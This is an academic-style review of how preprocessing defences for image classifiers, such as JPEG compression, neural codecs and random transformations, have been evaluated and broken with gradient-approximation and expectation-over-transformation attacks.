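In *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, Shin and Song (2017) write each step of JPEG as a formula. The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values to one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is 0.299 times the red value plus 0.587 times the green and 0.114 times the blue. The encoder then averages the two colour channels over 2 by 2 blocks of pixels, because people see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness.

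Next it cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 values $v_{xy}$ of a block as 64 coefficients:

$$C_{ij} = \tfrac14\,\alpha_i\alpha_j\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} v_{xy}\cos\frac{(2x+1)i\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)j\pi}{16}.$$

Here $\alpha_0 = 1/\sqrt2$ and every other α is 1. Each coefficient measures how much of one wave pattern the block contains. $C_{00}$ is proportional to the block's average, and $C_{77}$ measures the finest pattern, which alternates from pixel to pixel in both directions.

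The transform itself loses nothing. The loss comes when the encoder divides each coefficient by an entry in a fixed table $Q$ and rounds to the nearest whole number:

$$D_{ij} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{C_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}\right).$$

In the standard brightness table, the entry is 16 for the lowest frequency and 99 for the highest. The quality setting multiplies the whole table by 2 at quality 25, 1 at quality 50 and 0.5 at quality 75. The decoder multiplies each $D_{ij}$ by $Q_{ij}$ and reverses the other steps.

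Everything except the rounding is linear and passes gradients without difficulty. Rounding is a staircase. If $C_{ij}/Q_{ij}$ is 3.2, the result is 3, and it stays 3 for any value between 2.5 and 3.5. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the half-way points, where the function jumps and has no slope. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel $x_k$ is a sum of products that each contain one of these slopes:

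$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_{ij}}\cdot \mathrm{round}'\!\left(\frac{C_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{Q_{ij}}\frac{\partial C_{ij}}{\partial x_k} = 0.$$

The rounding step in JPEG compression has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD, which steps by the sign of the gradient, leaves the input unchanged. The loss still changes whenever a coefficient crosses the midpoint between two rounded values, so adversarial examples can exist even though the gradient provides no information about them.

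### Why small perturbations disappear

The DCT preserves Euclidean length, so if an attack moves every brightness value in a block up or down by ε in an irregular pattern, the coefficients also change by about ε each. At quality 75, the rounding steps run from 8 for the lowest frequency to about 50 for the highest. Photographs contain little very fine detail, so most high-frequency coefficients lie close to zero. A shift of ε = 1 on the 0–255 scale cannot bring them near 25, which is half-way from zero to the first nonzero level, so the encoder rounds them to zero with or without the attack.

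The low-frequency coefficients have smaller steps, and their values are spread out between the half-way points. A shift of 1 pushes about one in eight of them over a half-way point, and each of those then moves by the full step of 8, so on average this part of the perturbation survives. JPEG therefore removes the high-frequency part of a perturbation and keeps the low-frequency part. An attack computed without JPEG is not designed to favour low frequencies. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) found that iterative FGSM adds high-frequency signals that JPEG tends to discard, and *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) identifies the suppression of high frequencies as the main reason compression restores accuracy.

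The protection should fade as ε grows. At ε = 10, a typical shift is larger than the step for the lowest frequency and reaches half the step for many middle frequencies.

### Early tests with attacks that ignored the compression

In the earliest of these tests, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, using FGSM with maximum pixel changes of 1, 5 and 10 out of 255. They computed the attack on the network alone, then compressed the attacked images at JPEG quality 75. For the smallest change, compression raised accuracy from 23% to 48%, compared with 58% on clean images. For the largest, it raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%.

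Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether other noise of the same size would work as well as JPEG. For each attacked image, they took JPEG's changes, shuffled their positions at random and added them back. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the benefit depends on where JPEG makes its changes. They called JPEG "far from a solution" because even their largest perturbations were barely visible.

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) were more hopeful about JPEG compression in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*. They retrained a classifier on compressed images so that it would cope with JPEG artefacts, and called this vaccination. Their ensemble had nine such networks, one for each quality from 20 to 100 in steps of 10. Each network voted on nine compressed copies of the image, giving 81 votes. In the main test, they attacked the original network with FGSM and DeepFool and passed the resulting images to the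 ensemble. They suggested that the defender could switch to different qualities if an attacker learned of the scheme.

A year later, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) made the compression random in *SHIELD*. Their filter picks a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 for each 8-by-8 block, and four retrained networks vote on the result. They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacker had the weights of the original network but did not know about the defence.

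| Test | Images | Attack | Budget | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and colleagues | ImageNet | FGSM | 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| Dziugaite and colleagues | ImageNet | FGSM | 10/255 | 9% | 17% |
| Das and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.02 | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| Das and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | no fixed limit | 27.4% | 82.7% |
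| Das and colleagues, 2017 | Traffic signs | FGSM | 0.08 | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Das and colleagues, SHIELD | ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | no fixed limit | 10.3% | 71.9% |
| Das and colleagues, SHIELD | ImageNet | I-FGSM | ε = 4 | 7.5% | 65.6% |
| Das and colleagues, SHIELD | ImageNet | FGSM | ε = 4 | 18.4% | 59.3% |

SHIELD was almost as accurate under the Carlini-Wagner attack (71.9%) as on clean images (72.1%). But plain JPEG at quality 100, which discards very little, did better, with 74.4% under attack and 75.0% on clean images. Even the mildest JPEG compression undid the attack, which shows that the attack is fragile at κ = 0. The SHIELD paper explains that larger values of κ take too much computation, and that scaling up the finished perturbations would conflict with the attack's objective of keeping them small.

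FGSM was the most effective attack against SHIELD, although it was the weakest of the four on the undefended network. Feature squeezing showed the same reversal. The SHIELD paper mentions both ways of getting a gradient through JPEG but does not test either.

### A JPEG with a gradient

Shin and Song replaced the rounding with

$$\mathrm{round}(z) + \big(z-\mathrm{round}(z)\big)^3,$$

which never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Write $r$ for the distance from $z$ to the nearest whole number. The slope is then $3r^2$, which is zero at a whole number and reaches 0.75 half-way between two. This gives an attacker useful information. A fine-detail coefficient that JPEG is about to round to zero has a small $r$ and contributes almost nothing to the gradient, while a coefficient near a half-way point contributes a lot, and a small push there changes the compressed image.

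They attacked an ImageNet classifier with ten steps of I-FGSM, using 1,000 images, and evaluated the results with real JPEG. These are the success rates of the targeted version, with 1,000 possible classes, at a budget of 7/255:

| Gradient computed on | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare classifier | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Classifier behind quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
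| All four versions together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Shin and Song describe the rise from 0.1% to 69.1% as a 691-fold increase, but the baseline is one image in 1,000. The untargeted results give a better sense of scale. At quality 25 and a budget of only 1/255, accuracy was 52.0% when I-FGSM ignored JPEG and 12.9% when the attack computed gradients through it.

An attack tuned to one JPEG quality did poorly at the others, but a single perturbation can work at every quality in the set, so switching among them whenever an attacker finds out the current one would not stop the attack. The attack in the last row of the table finds such a perturbation by combining the gradients from four versions of the system, with more weight on those it is not yet fooling. It even did better at quality 25 than the attack designed for that quality alone, probably because ten steps were too few for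 the specialised attack to reach its best result.

Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, applied the same idea to SHIELD; several of the defence's original authors took part. They averaged the networks' raw scores in place of the majority vote, and averaged again over JPEG at the four qualities:

$$\frac{1}{4\cdot 4}\sum_{\text{networks } m}\ \sum_{q\in\{20,40,60,80\}} f_m\big(\mathrm{JPEG}(x,q)\big).$$

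After 20 steps of targeted PGD, SHIELD classified 17 of 1,000 images correctly and gave 643 of them the attacker's chosen label, the class that had seemed least likely. Training the four networks separately from scratch, instead of retraining copies of one network, reduced the attack's success rate from 64.3% to 48.9%. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the largest in SHIELD's own tests, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from the larger perturbation. Shin and Song's result at 1/255 suggests that an attack through the filter would also have caused many misclassifications at a smaller budget.

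Later work uses other substitutes for rounding. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) uses a Fourier series, and *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes an older method that adds random noise as wide as one rounding step. Attackers outside the laboratory often also have to guess the JPEG quality setting. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) estimates it from data, because almost all social networks recompress uploaded pictures.

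Some attacks change the image after compression, so they need no gradient through JPEG. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) studies an attacker of this kind. Such results are not evidence for or against JPEG as a filter, because the filter has already run when the attacker changes the image.

### Borrowing a gradient

Writing a differentiable copy takes work, and some filters are harder to copy than JPEG. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) asks for less. The attacker runs the real filter to get $g(\hat x)$, runs the classifier on the result, and computes the gradient back to the classifier's input. At that point a substitute takes over. Athalye and colleagues start with the simplest one, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Since $g(x)\approx x$, they treat its derivative as 1:

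$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big)\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=g(\hat x)}.$$

In the general form, the attacker picks any differentiable function $s$ that behaves like $g$ and uses its matrix of derivatives, $J_s$:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big)\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx J_s(\hat x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=g(\hat x)}.$$

The same replacement works for any layer inside the network that lacks a useful gradient.

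The real filter has to stay in the forward pass because the attacker needs to know how the classifier behaves on $g(\hat x)$, the image it will receive. Replacing the filter with the identity in both the forward and backward passes would remove it from the computation and leave an oblivious attack. Using a closer substitute $s$ in both passes leads the attack towards images that fool $f(s(x))$, and some of them will fail against $f(g(x))$. Shin and Song could use their approximation in both passes because it follows real JPEG so closely. Against two other defences, Athalye and colleagues found that using a substitute in both passes was completely ineffective in one case and many times less effective than BPDA in the other.

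BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step points only roughly in the right direction. The errors can cancel over many steps if they are random.

In the four-pixel example, where the filter averages pixels in pairs, BPDA with the identity as substitute makes the same error at every step. It follows the bare classifier's gradient, which is constant, so running the real filter in the forward pass makes no difference. Each step repeats the oblivious step that the filter cancels. BPDA fails at every ε, while an attack using the exact derivative of the averaging step finds adversarial examples once ε exceeds 0.05. A filter can leave clean images unchanged and still have a derivative very different from the identity. Testers should therefore differentiate a filter's differentiable steps exactly and use substitutes only for the others.

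JPEG includes a step similar to this filter, the 2-by-2 averaging of the colour channels, and using the identity for the whole codec in the backward pass ignores it. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a method for altering photographs so that others cannot train a deepfake generator on them, uses the identity only for the rounding step, which handles the colour averaging correctly. For brightness this changes little, because without rounding in the backward pass, dividing by $Q$ cancels multiplying by $Q$, the DCT cancels its inverse, and the identity is left. The paper says its differentiable layer lets the optimiser perceive which frequencies survive compression, but for brightness that information can only come from the forward pass. With Shin and Song's cubic, the gradient carries it too.

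In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested all of these attacks on an ImageNet classifier protected by JPEG compression, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Accuracy on clean images was 70.3%. Ten steps of PGD computed on the classifier alone reduced it to 65.7%, ten steps of BPDA with the identity reduced it to 18.7%, and ten steps through a differentiable JPEG reduced it to 8.7%. With 400 steps through the differentiable JPEG, accuracy was 0.26% on a sample of 5,000 images.

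### Codecs built from neural networks

*Keep It Real* is mainly about a newer kind of filter, the neural codec, which uses one trained network to encode an image and another to rebuild it. Some codecs are designed only for low distortion, meaning that the rebuilt image should be close to the original. Others are also designed for realism, meaning that the rebuilt images as a group should be statistically like natural photographs. A realistic codec fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where it has discarded the original. Räber and colleagues asked whether realism makes a codec a better defence.

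The attacks included the oblivious attack, PGD through the codec, BPDA with the identity, and BPDA with a U-Net, an image-to-image network trained to imitate each codec. Another attack was designed to make the codec distort the image as much as possible, without using the classifier. For codecs with adjustable realism, a further attack used the gradient from the same codec at a different setting. HiFiC is a realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, and CRDR has a realism control. The following accuracies are for a budget of 8/255.

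| Codec | Clean | Oblivious PGD | PGD through codec | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% | 33.6% | 12.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

Hyperprior is differentiable, but its gradient is useless for attacking it. When Räber and colleagues replaced that gradient with random numbers, PGD did about as well as before, even over 400 steps. A tester who relied on PGD through the codec would therefore have judged Hyperprior almost invulnerable. Differentiating a filter exactly is only a first step in testing it, and an oblivious attack that beats a white-box one is a clear warning that the white-box attack is too weak.

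They found that repeated JPEG compression also gives a useless gradient. Earlier work had claimed that compressing an image many times strengthens the defence. Against 50 rounds of JPEG, an attack computed through all 50 rounds left 67.9% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, while an attack computed through a single round left 7.1%. An attack computed through 25 rounds left 78.9% accuracy even on a classifier with no filter. This is probably because the coefficients lie close to whole numbers after one round, where the slope of Shin and Song's cubic approximation to rounding is nearly zero. The slope is at most 0.75 in the first round, about 0.05 in the second and about 0.00001 in the third, and the gradient contains the product of the slopes from every round.

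High-realism CRDR is a harder case, because no attack in the table brought it close to zero. The PGD runs there used only ten steps, though, and longer ones lowered the figures considerably:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
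| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Part of the realistic version's advantage is its higher accuracy on clean images, 62% against 46% for the other version. But realism also seems to make these attacks harder. After 400 steps at 4/255, the realistic version kept 31% of its clean accuracy, while the other version kept 17%.

Räber and colleagues go further and conclude that the effect is not due to masked gradients. One reason they give is that an attack with 400 steps and a budget of 16/255 reduces accuracy to 1.3%. They argue that if an attack succeeds at large budgets, its failures at small budgets are more likely to reflect real robustness. This is weak evidence, because an attack whose direction is partly wrong can also succeed when the budget is large enough. For example, the oblivious L2 attack on the four-pixel filter failed up to a budget of about 0.51, although adversarial examples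 existed from 0.1.

They also measured how much the loss varies around attacked images. The standard deviation was 0.33 with low realism, 0.32 with high realism and 0.05 on the bare classifier. Realism therefore does not make the loss surface rougher, but the surface is much rougher with either version of the codec than on the bare classifier, so this comparison can't rule out that better optimisation of gradient attacks would find more adversarial examples.

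Some of their other results suggest that it would. Against high-realism CRDR at 8/255, an attack using the gradient from a lower realism setting left 21.2% accuracy, while one using the codec's own gradient left 23.9%. When the defence applied CRDR several times, attacks computed through fewer rounds worked better, and Räber and colleagues concede that CRDR still has some gradient masking that standard PGD doesn't fully overcome. So 19.2% at 4/255 is an upper estimate, and nobody yet knows how far a better attack would lower it. They also did not repeat the experiments with several random seeds.

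Even the higher ten-step figure, about 36%, is low compared with the accuracy of classifiers trained for robustness. Räber and colleagues took eleven of the best ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard, which kept between 58% and 71% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Putting CRDR in front of them lowered each model's accuracy under this attack by four to six points.

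## Random transformations and the number of samples an attack needs

An attacker can predict what a filter will do to an image if it always treats that image the same way. A random filter draws new settings for every image, so a perturbation fitted to one draw may fail on another. The result of a test therefore depends on how many draws the attack takes into account.

### Random resizing and padding

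In 2018, Xie and colleagues proposed a filter for ImageNet classifiers that changes only the size and position of an image. It scales a 299-by-299 image to a random size below 331 by 331 and places it at a random position on a black 331-by-331 background. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position.

Xie and colleagues tried three attacks. One ignored the filter, one assumed that it always applied the same combination of transformations, and the strongest targeted a small fixed set of combinations at once. The strongest attack reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, a standard network, to 32.8% on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a wider range of combinations as "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge.

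Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set of combinations, so the perturbation worked on those few but not on the thousands of others. When they drew new combinations at every step instead, accuracy fell to 0% at an L∞ budget of 0.031, and every image received the label the attacker had chosen. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

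### How many draws are enough?

Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), attacks the average loss over all draws. Write $g_\theta$ for the filter with random settings θ. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from $m$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(f(g_\theta(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x L(f(g_\theta(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f(g_{\theta_j}(x)),y).$$

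Suppose the gradient with respect to one pixel value has a mean of 0.1 over all draws, and a single draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging $m$ draws reduces the standard deviation of the noise to $1/\sqrt m$. The estimate has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt m)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. One draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, 25 draws 69% and 100 draws 84%.

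A success rate of 54% is still useful to the attacker because an image has hundreds of thousands of values. If they all had this mean and this noise, 54% of the changes would help the attacker and 46% would hurt. To a linear approximation, the step would raise the average loss by 8% of the increase from a step with every sign right. With 25 draws the figure is 38%, and with 100 draws it is 68%.

The attacker can also spread the draws over many steps. If each sign step moves the pixel value by α, the net movement after 100 steps with one draw each has a mean of 8.0α and a standard deviation of 10.0α, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.80. A single step based on 100 draws has a mean of 0.68α and a standard deviation of 0.73α, a ratio of 0.93. The 100 one-draw steps therefore do almost as well as the single step, and about 137 of them would match its ratio. For the 100 steps to give the same average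 movement as the single step, each must be about a twelfth of α.

This calculation treats the gradient as constant and ignores the projection back into the budget. In a real attack, the gradient changes as the image changes, which favours many steps because the attack recomputes the gradient at each one.

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether averaging over several random draws within a step is necessary. They measured an attack's computation as the number of steps times the number of draws per step. Against a filter that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, ten steps with five draws each and fifty steps with one draw each both succeeded on 100% of images in untargeted attacks and 99% in targeted ones, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

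They then reran published EOT attacks with one draw per step:

| Defence | Original steps × draws | Success | Steps with one draw | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random removal of neurons inside the network | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Detector that tests an image's response to noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The supposedly impossible attack on random resizing had taken 30,000 gradient computations per image. Gao and colleagues needed only 200, so their attack sampled at most 1.6% of the possible combinations. Against random cropping, they reached 99% success with one random draw per step after making the step size a hundred times smaller. They conclude that most of these defences were not random enough to stop ordinary PGD, though they do not advise testers to stop using EOT.

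Some researchers count the extra work for the attacker as protection. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) used BPDA and EOT to defeat three randomised filters, one of which added random noise to every pixel before feature squeezing. More randomness forced their attacks to use more iterations or larger perturbations, and they suggest that randomness might be safe where the attacker has to work in real time. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Larger perturbations do matter, however, because they can put a successful attack outside the perturbation budget.

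### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff and colleagues went much further in 2019 with the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which uses 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, swirls, added noise, cropping and changes of colour and contrast. For each image, BaRT picks several of them, up to ten in the published tests, and applies them in random order, each at a random strength. Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack 24 times as high as adversarial training had achieved.

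The attack seemed reasonably careful. It ran PGD for 40 steps and averaged the gradient over 40 random draws at each step, for a total of 1,600 gradient computations per image. For BPDA, it used small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations.

BaRT's developers argued that it works because no single perturbation can remain effective under so many different transformations. As evidence, they measured the cosine between the gradients at successive steps of the PGD attack, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its average absolute value was 0.37 with one transformation and 0.016 with ten. They took this to mean that PGD was moving almost at random because there was no successful perturbation to find.

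But noise alone could produce such a low cosine. If the mean of each gradient component is a fiftieth of its standard deviation across draws, two independent averages of 40 draws have a cosine of about $0.02^2/(0.02^2+1/40)$, or 0.016. The gradients would then share a direction, but it would be hard to estimate from so few draws. Errors in the substitute networks could make it even harder to detect.

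Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested the substitutes. BaRT's original code and weights were unavailable, so they rebuilt it and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They ran 40 steps of PGD with EOT at a budget of 16/255 and changed only the backward pass.

| Gradient of the transformations | 26 transformations | 21 differentiable ones |
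|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained substitutes for most, identity for a few | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for all | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, substitutes elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The trained networks did worse than the identity, which takes no training. On the differentiable transformations, attacks that used these networks overstated accuracy by 39 points compared with attacks that used the exact gradient. Most of BaRT's transformations have an exact gradient, so the original evaluation had replaced exact gradients with worse approximations.

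Sitawarin and colleagues offer four possible explanations, which they did not test separately. The substitute networks can move information by only about 11 pixels, while cropping and enlarging an image 224 pixels wide can move its content much further. Training may have stopped at a poor solution. The networks were trained on unaltered images, but during an attack they receive images that other transformations have already altered. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the transformations together, so one bad derivative can ruin the whole gradient.

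The training objective may also be a cause. It trains a network to produce an output image close to the real one, but the attack uses only the network's derivative, which can be badly wrong even when the images are close, as the identity's derivative was for the four-pixel filter.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, design filters to exploit the weakness of substitutes. They look for random filters that have no usable derivative and change the image a lot without changing the classifier's answer. One of their filters combines a form of compression with random dropping and displacement of pixels. They report that BPDA with EOT succeeds less than 7% of the time even after 10,000 rounds.

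However, they describe BPDA as replacing the filter with the identity, which assigns a pixel's gradient to the wrong place if the filter has moved that pixel. For any one random draw, dropping and moving pixels is a linear operation with an exact derivative, so an attacker needs a substitute only for the compression. They also evaluated only targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones. The 7% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a better attack would achieve. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend the opposite: random defences should use only differentiable transformations, so that testers can evaluate them reliably.

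### Less noise from the same draws

Even with exact gradients, plain EOT can be far too weak. Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest random filter they could from a pool of 33 differentiable transformations. They tuned its settings with Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that used accuracy under attack as its score. The defended system averages the classifier's probabilities over many draws. They attacked it with plain EOT, with AutoAttack and with a new attack of their own:

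| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| PGD with plain EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT, 10 draws | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, the new attack lowers accuracy by another 64 points at the same budget. Sitawarin and colleagues explain the difference by the noise in the gradient. For a smooth, convex problem, a standard result bounds the error after $T$ noisy steps by a quantity of order

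$$\frac1T+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt T},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging $m$ draws at each step turns the second term into $\sigma/\sqrt{mT}$, so for that term only the total number of draws matters. The first term shrinks only with more steps. A classifier's loss is not convex, so this is a guide rather than a guarantee, but it agrees with the rerun attacks in which steps replaced draws.

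The new attack reduces the effect of σ in three ways. Plain EOT computes the cross-entropy for each draw and averages the results. Draws on which the network is confidently right then contribute almost no gradient, and the draws that already fool it dominate. The new attack averages the raw scores first and then maximises the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one:

$$\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)-F_y(x),\qquad F(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[f(g_\theta(x))\big].$$

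The next change to the attack is to treat each draw of the filter as a separate classifier, so that a perturbation computed on some draws has to transfer to others. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, reducing the gradient through the layers themselves improves transfer, and Sitawarin and colleagues halved that gradient. Three other techniques for improving transfer weakened this attack.

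The last change is momentum, a running sum of past gradients that averages the noise over steps as well as random draws. The attack combines six such sums with different decay rates. Momentum without the new loss reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. With all three changes, accuracy took more than a thousand steps to level off, so the 40 steps used in BaRT's original evaluation would have been too few even with good gradients.

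AutoAttack, which is normally used to guard against weak testing, did worse than plain EOT. Its component attacks usually stop as soon as an image is misclassified once, but with a random filter, that one misclassification may be due to chance. AutoAttack's special mode for randomised defences left accuracy on Imagenette at 88.6%, almost the same as with no attack.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the tester counts errors. If a classifier gets an image wrong on half of all random draws, the attack's success rate is 99.9% when one error in ten attempts is enough, 0.1% when all ten must be errors, and 50% when averaged over draws. Sitawarin and colleagues report averages. AutoAttack remained weak even when they counted one error at any point during its run as a success, leaving accuracy at 77.3% on Imagenette.

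On CIFAR-10, the random filter may give some real protection. Under attack, the filtered network had 29.9% accuracy and an ordinary network had 0%, but two adversarially trained networks without a filter kept 45.3% and 46.9%. On Imagenette, the filtered network kept only 6.3%, while adversarially trained networks without a filter kept 37.1% and 33.2%. These results discredit the original attack method, but they do not measure the accuracy of the original ImageNet system because they come from a rebuilt BaRT and a newly tuned filter on smaller datasets.

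### Does training remove the protection?

A strong random filter also harms clean accuracy, so its designers usually retrain the classifier on filtered images. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the defence. Let $F$ be the classifier's final label. If the classifier has learned to ignore the randomness completely, then

$$F(g_\theta(x))=F(x)\quad\text{for every draw }\theta\text{ and every image }x.$$

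Since this includes attacked images, any adversarial example for the bare classifier also works on the defended system, and even an oblivious attack succeeds.

Real classifiers are only partly invariant to random transformations. To study this case, Gao and colleagues use a problem with one input value $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Without the filter, the classifier checks whether $x$ is positive. The filter adds a random shift with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker can move $x$ by up to 1. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary from 0 to 1. The system then takes a majority vote over many draws of the random shift.

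The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* works out the share of initially correct answers that survive the attack. Its formulas also give the share of all inputs that stay correct, which is the usual robust accuracy:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive | All inputs still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
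| Random shift, boundary retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting the protection strictly decreases as the classifier becomes more invariant. The proof assumes that the filter only adds a random shift, that retraining only moves the boundary, and that voting comes after retraining, and it depends on how they measure robustness. The filter raises the survival rate from 59.4% to 70.4% only because it lowers the number of inputs classified correctly before the attack. The share of all inputs that stay correct is 50% in every row.

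Robust accuracy does change at other attack budgets. If the attacker can move $x$ by 1.5, it is 31% without the filter, 39% with the random shift and 36% after retraining, so the filter helps and retraining removes part of the gain. At 0.5, it is 69% without the filter, 61% with the random shift and 64% after retraining, so retraining improves both clean and robust accuracy. The trade-off is therefore less general than the theorem suggests.

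The example also leaves out the noise that makes EOT necessary, because with one input value the attacker always knows whether to raise or lower it. An image classifier may tolerate the randomness on clean photographs but still react to it on attacked ones, so retraining may not remove all the protection. Gao and colleagues did find, in experiments on ImageNet and Imagenette, that robustness fell as they fine-tuned the classifier on filtered images.

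In slides for a talk on this work, Gao calls stochastic preprocessing defences unpromising, but notes that they still make black-box attacks harder. Gao suggests using randomness to make the attacker solve several problems whose solutions do not transfer to one another.

### DRIFT: gradients that disagree

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) defends a fixed classifier with four small neural networks, each of which adds a learned correction to the image. The system picks one of these filters at random for each classification. The filters are trained to preserve clean accuracy, to resist perturbations computed on the classifier alone, and to produce gradients that point in different directions. Training encourages the last property by penalising the squared cosine between the gradients through different filters.

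The reported accuracy of a ResNet-v2 against PGD with BPDA and EOT at ε = 4/255 is 60.19%, compared with 84.66% on clean ImageNet images. The attack ran for 40 steps and averaged gradients over five random draws per step, for a total of 200 gradient computations per image. It used the identity function as BPDA's substitute for the transformation.

The filters are differentiable, so the attacker doesn't need BPDA, and using the identity in the backward pass discards the derivatives that training has shaped. In the same paper, PGD with EOT alone lowers accuracy to 53.78%, and AutoAttack with EOT lowers it to 50.12%. The best available upper estimate of this model's accuracy under attack is therefore about 50%.

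Five draws were also too few. Guesmi and Shafique varied the number on ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier:

| ε | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At 4/255, increasing the draws from five to twenty lowered accuracy by 19 points, and accuracy was still falling. At 1/255, accuracy with five draws was higher than the 80.5% the paper reports for clean images, so either that attack had almost no effect or the test images differed.

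With only four filters, the attacker can compute this gradient exactly by averaging the gradients through each filter, instead of estimating it by random sampling. This takes four gradient computations per step, one fewer than the published attack uses. That attack's five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time.

The theory in *DRIFT* concerns a perturbation computed on one filter and then tried on the others. Guesmi and Shafique show that such perturbations transfer poorly, leaving between 42.5% and 77.3% accuracy on the other filters. An attacker who knows the defence would target all four filters together. If the four gradients have equal length and are exactly perpendicular, a step along their sum raises the loss through every filter, half as fast as a step of the same Euclidean length aimed at that filter alone. Perpendicular gradients might therefore double the L2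 budget the attacker needs, but they do not block the attack. Blocking it would require gradients that oppose one another, and the squared cosine penalises opposed gradients as heavily as aligned ones.

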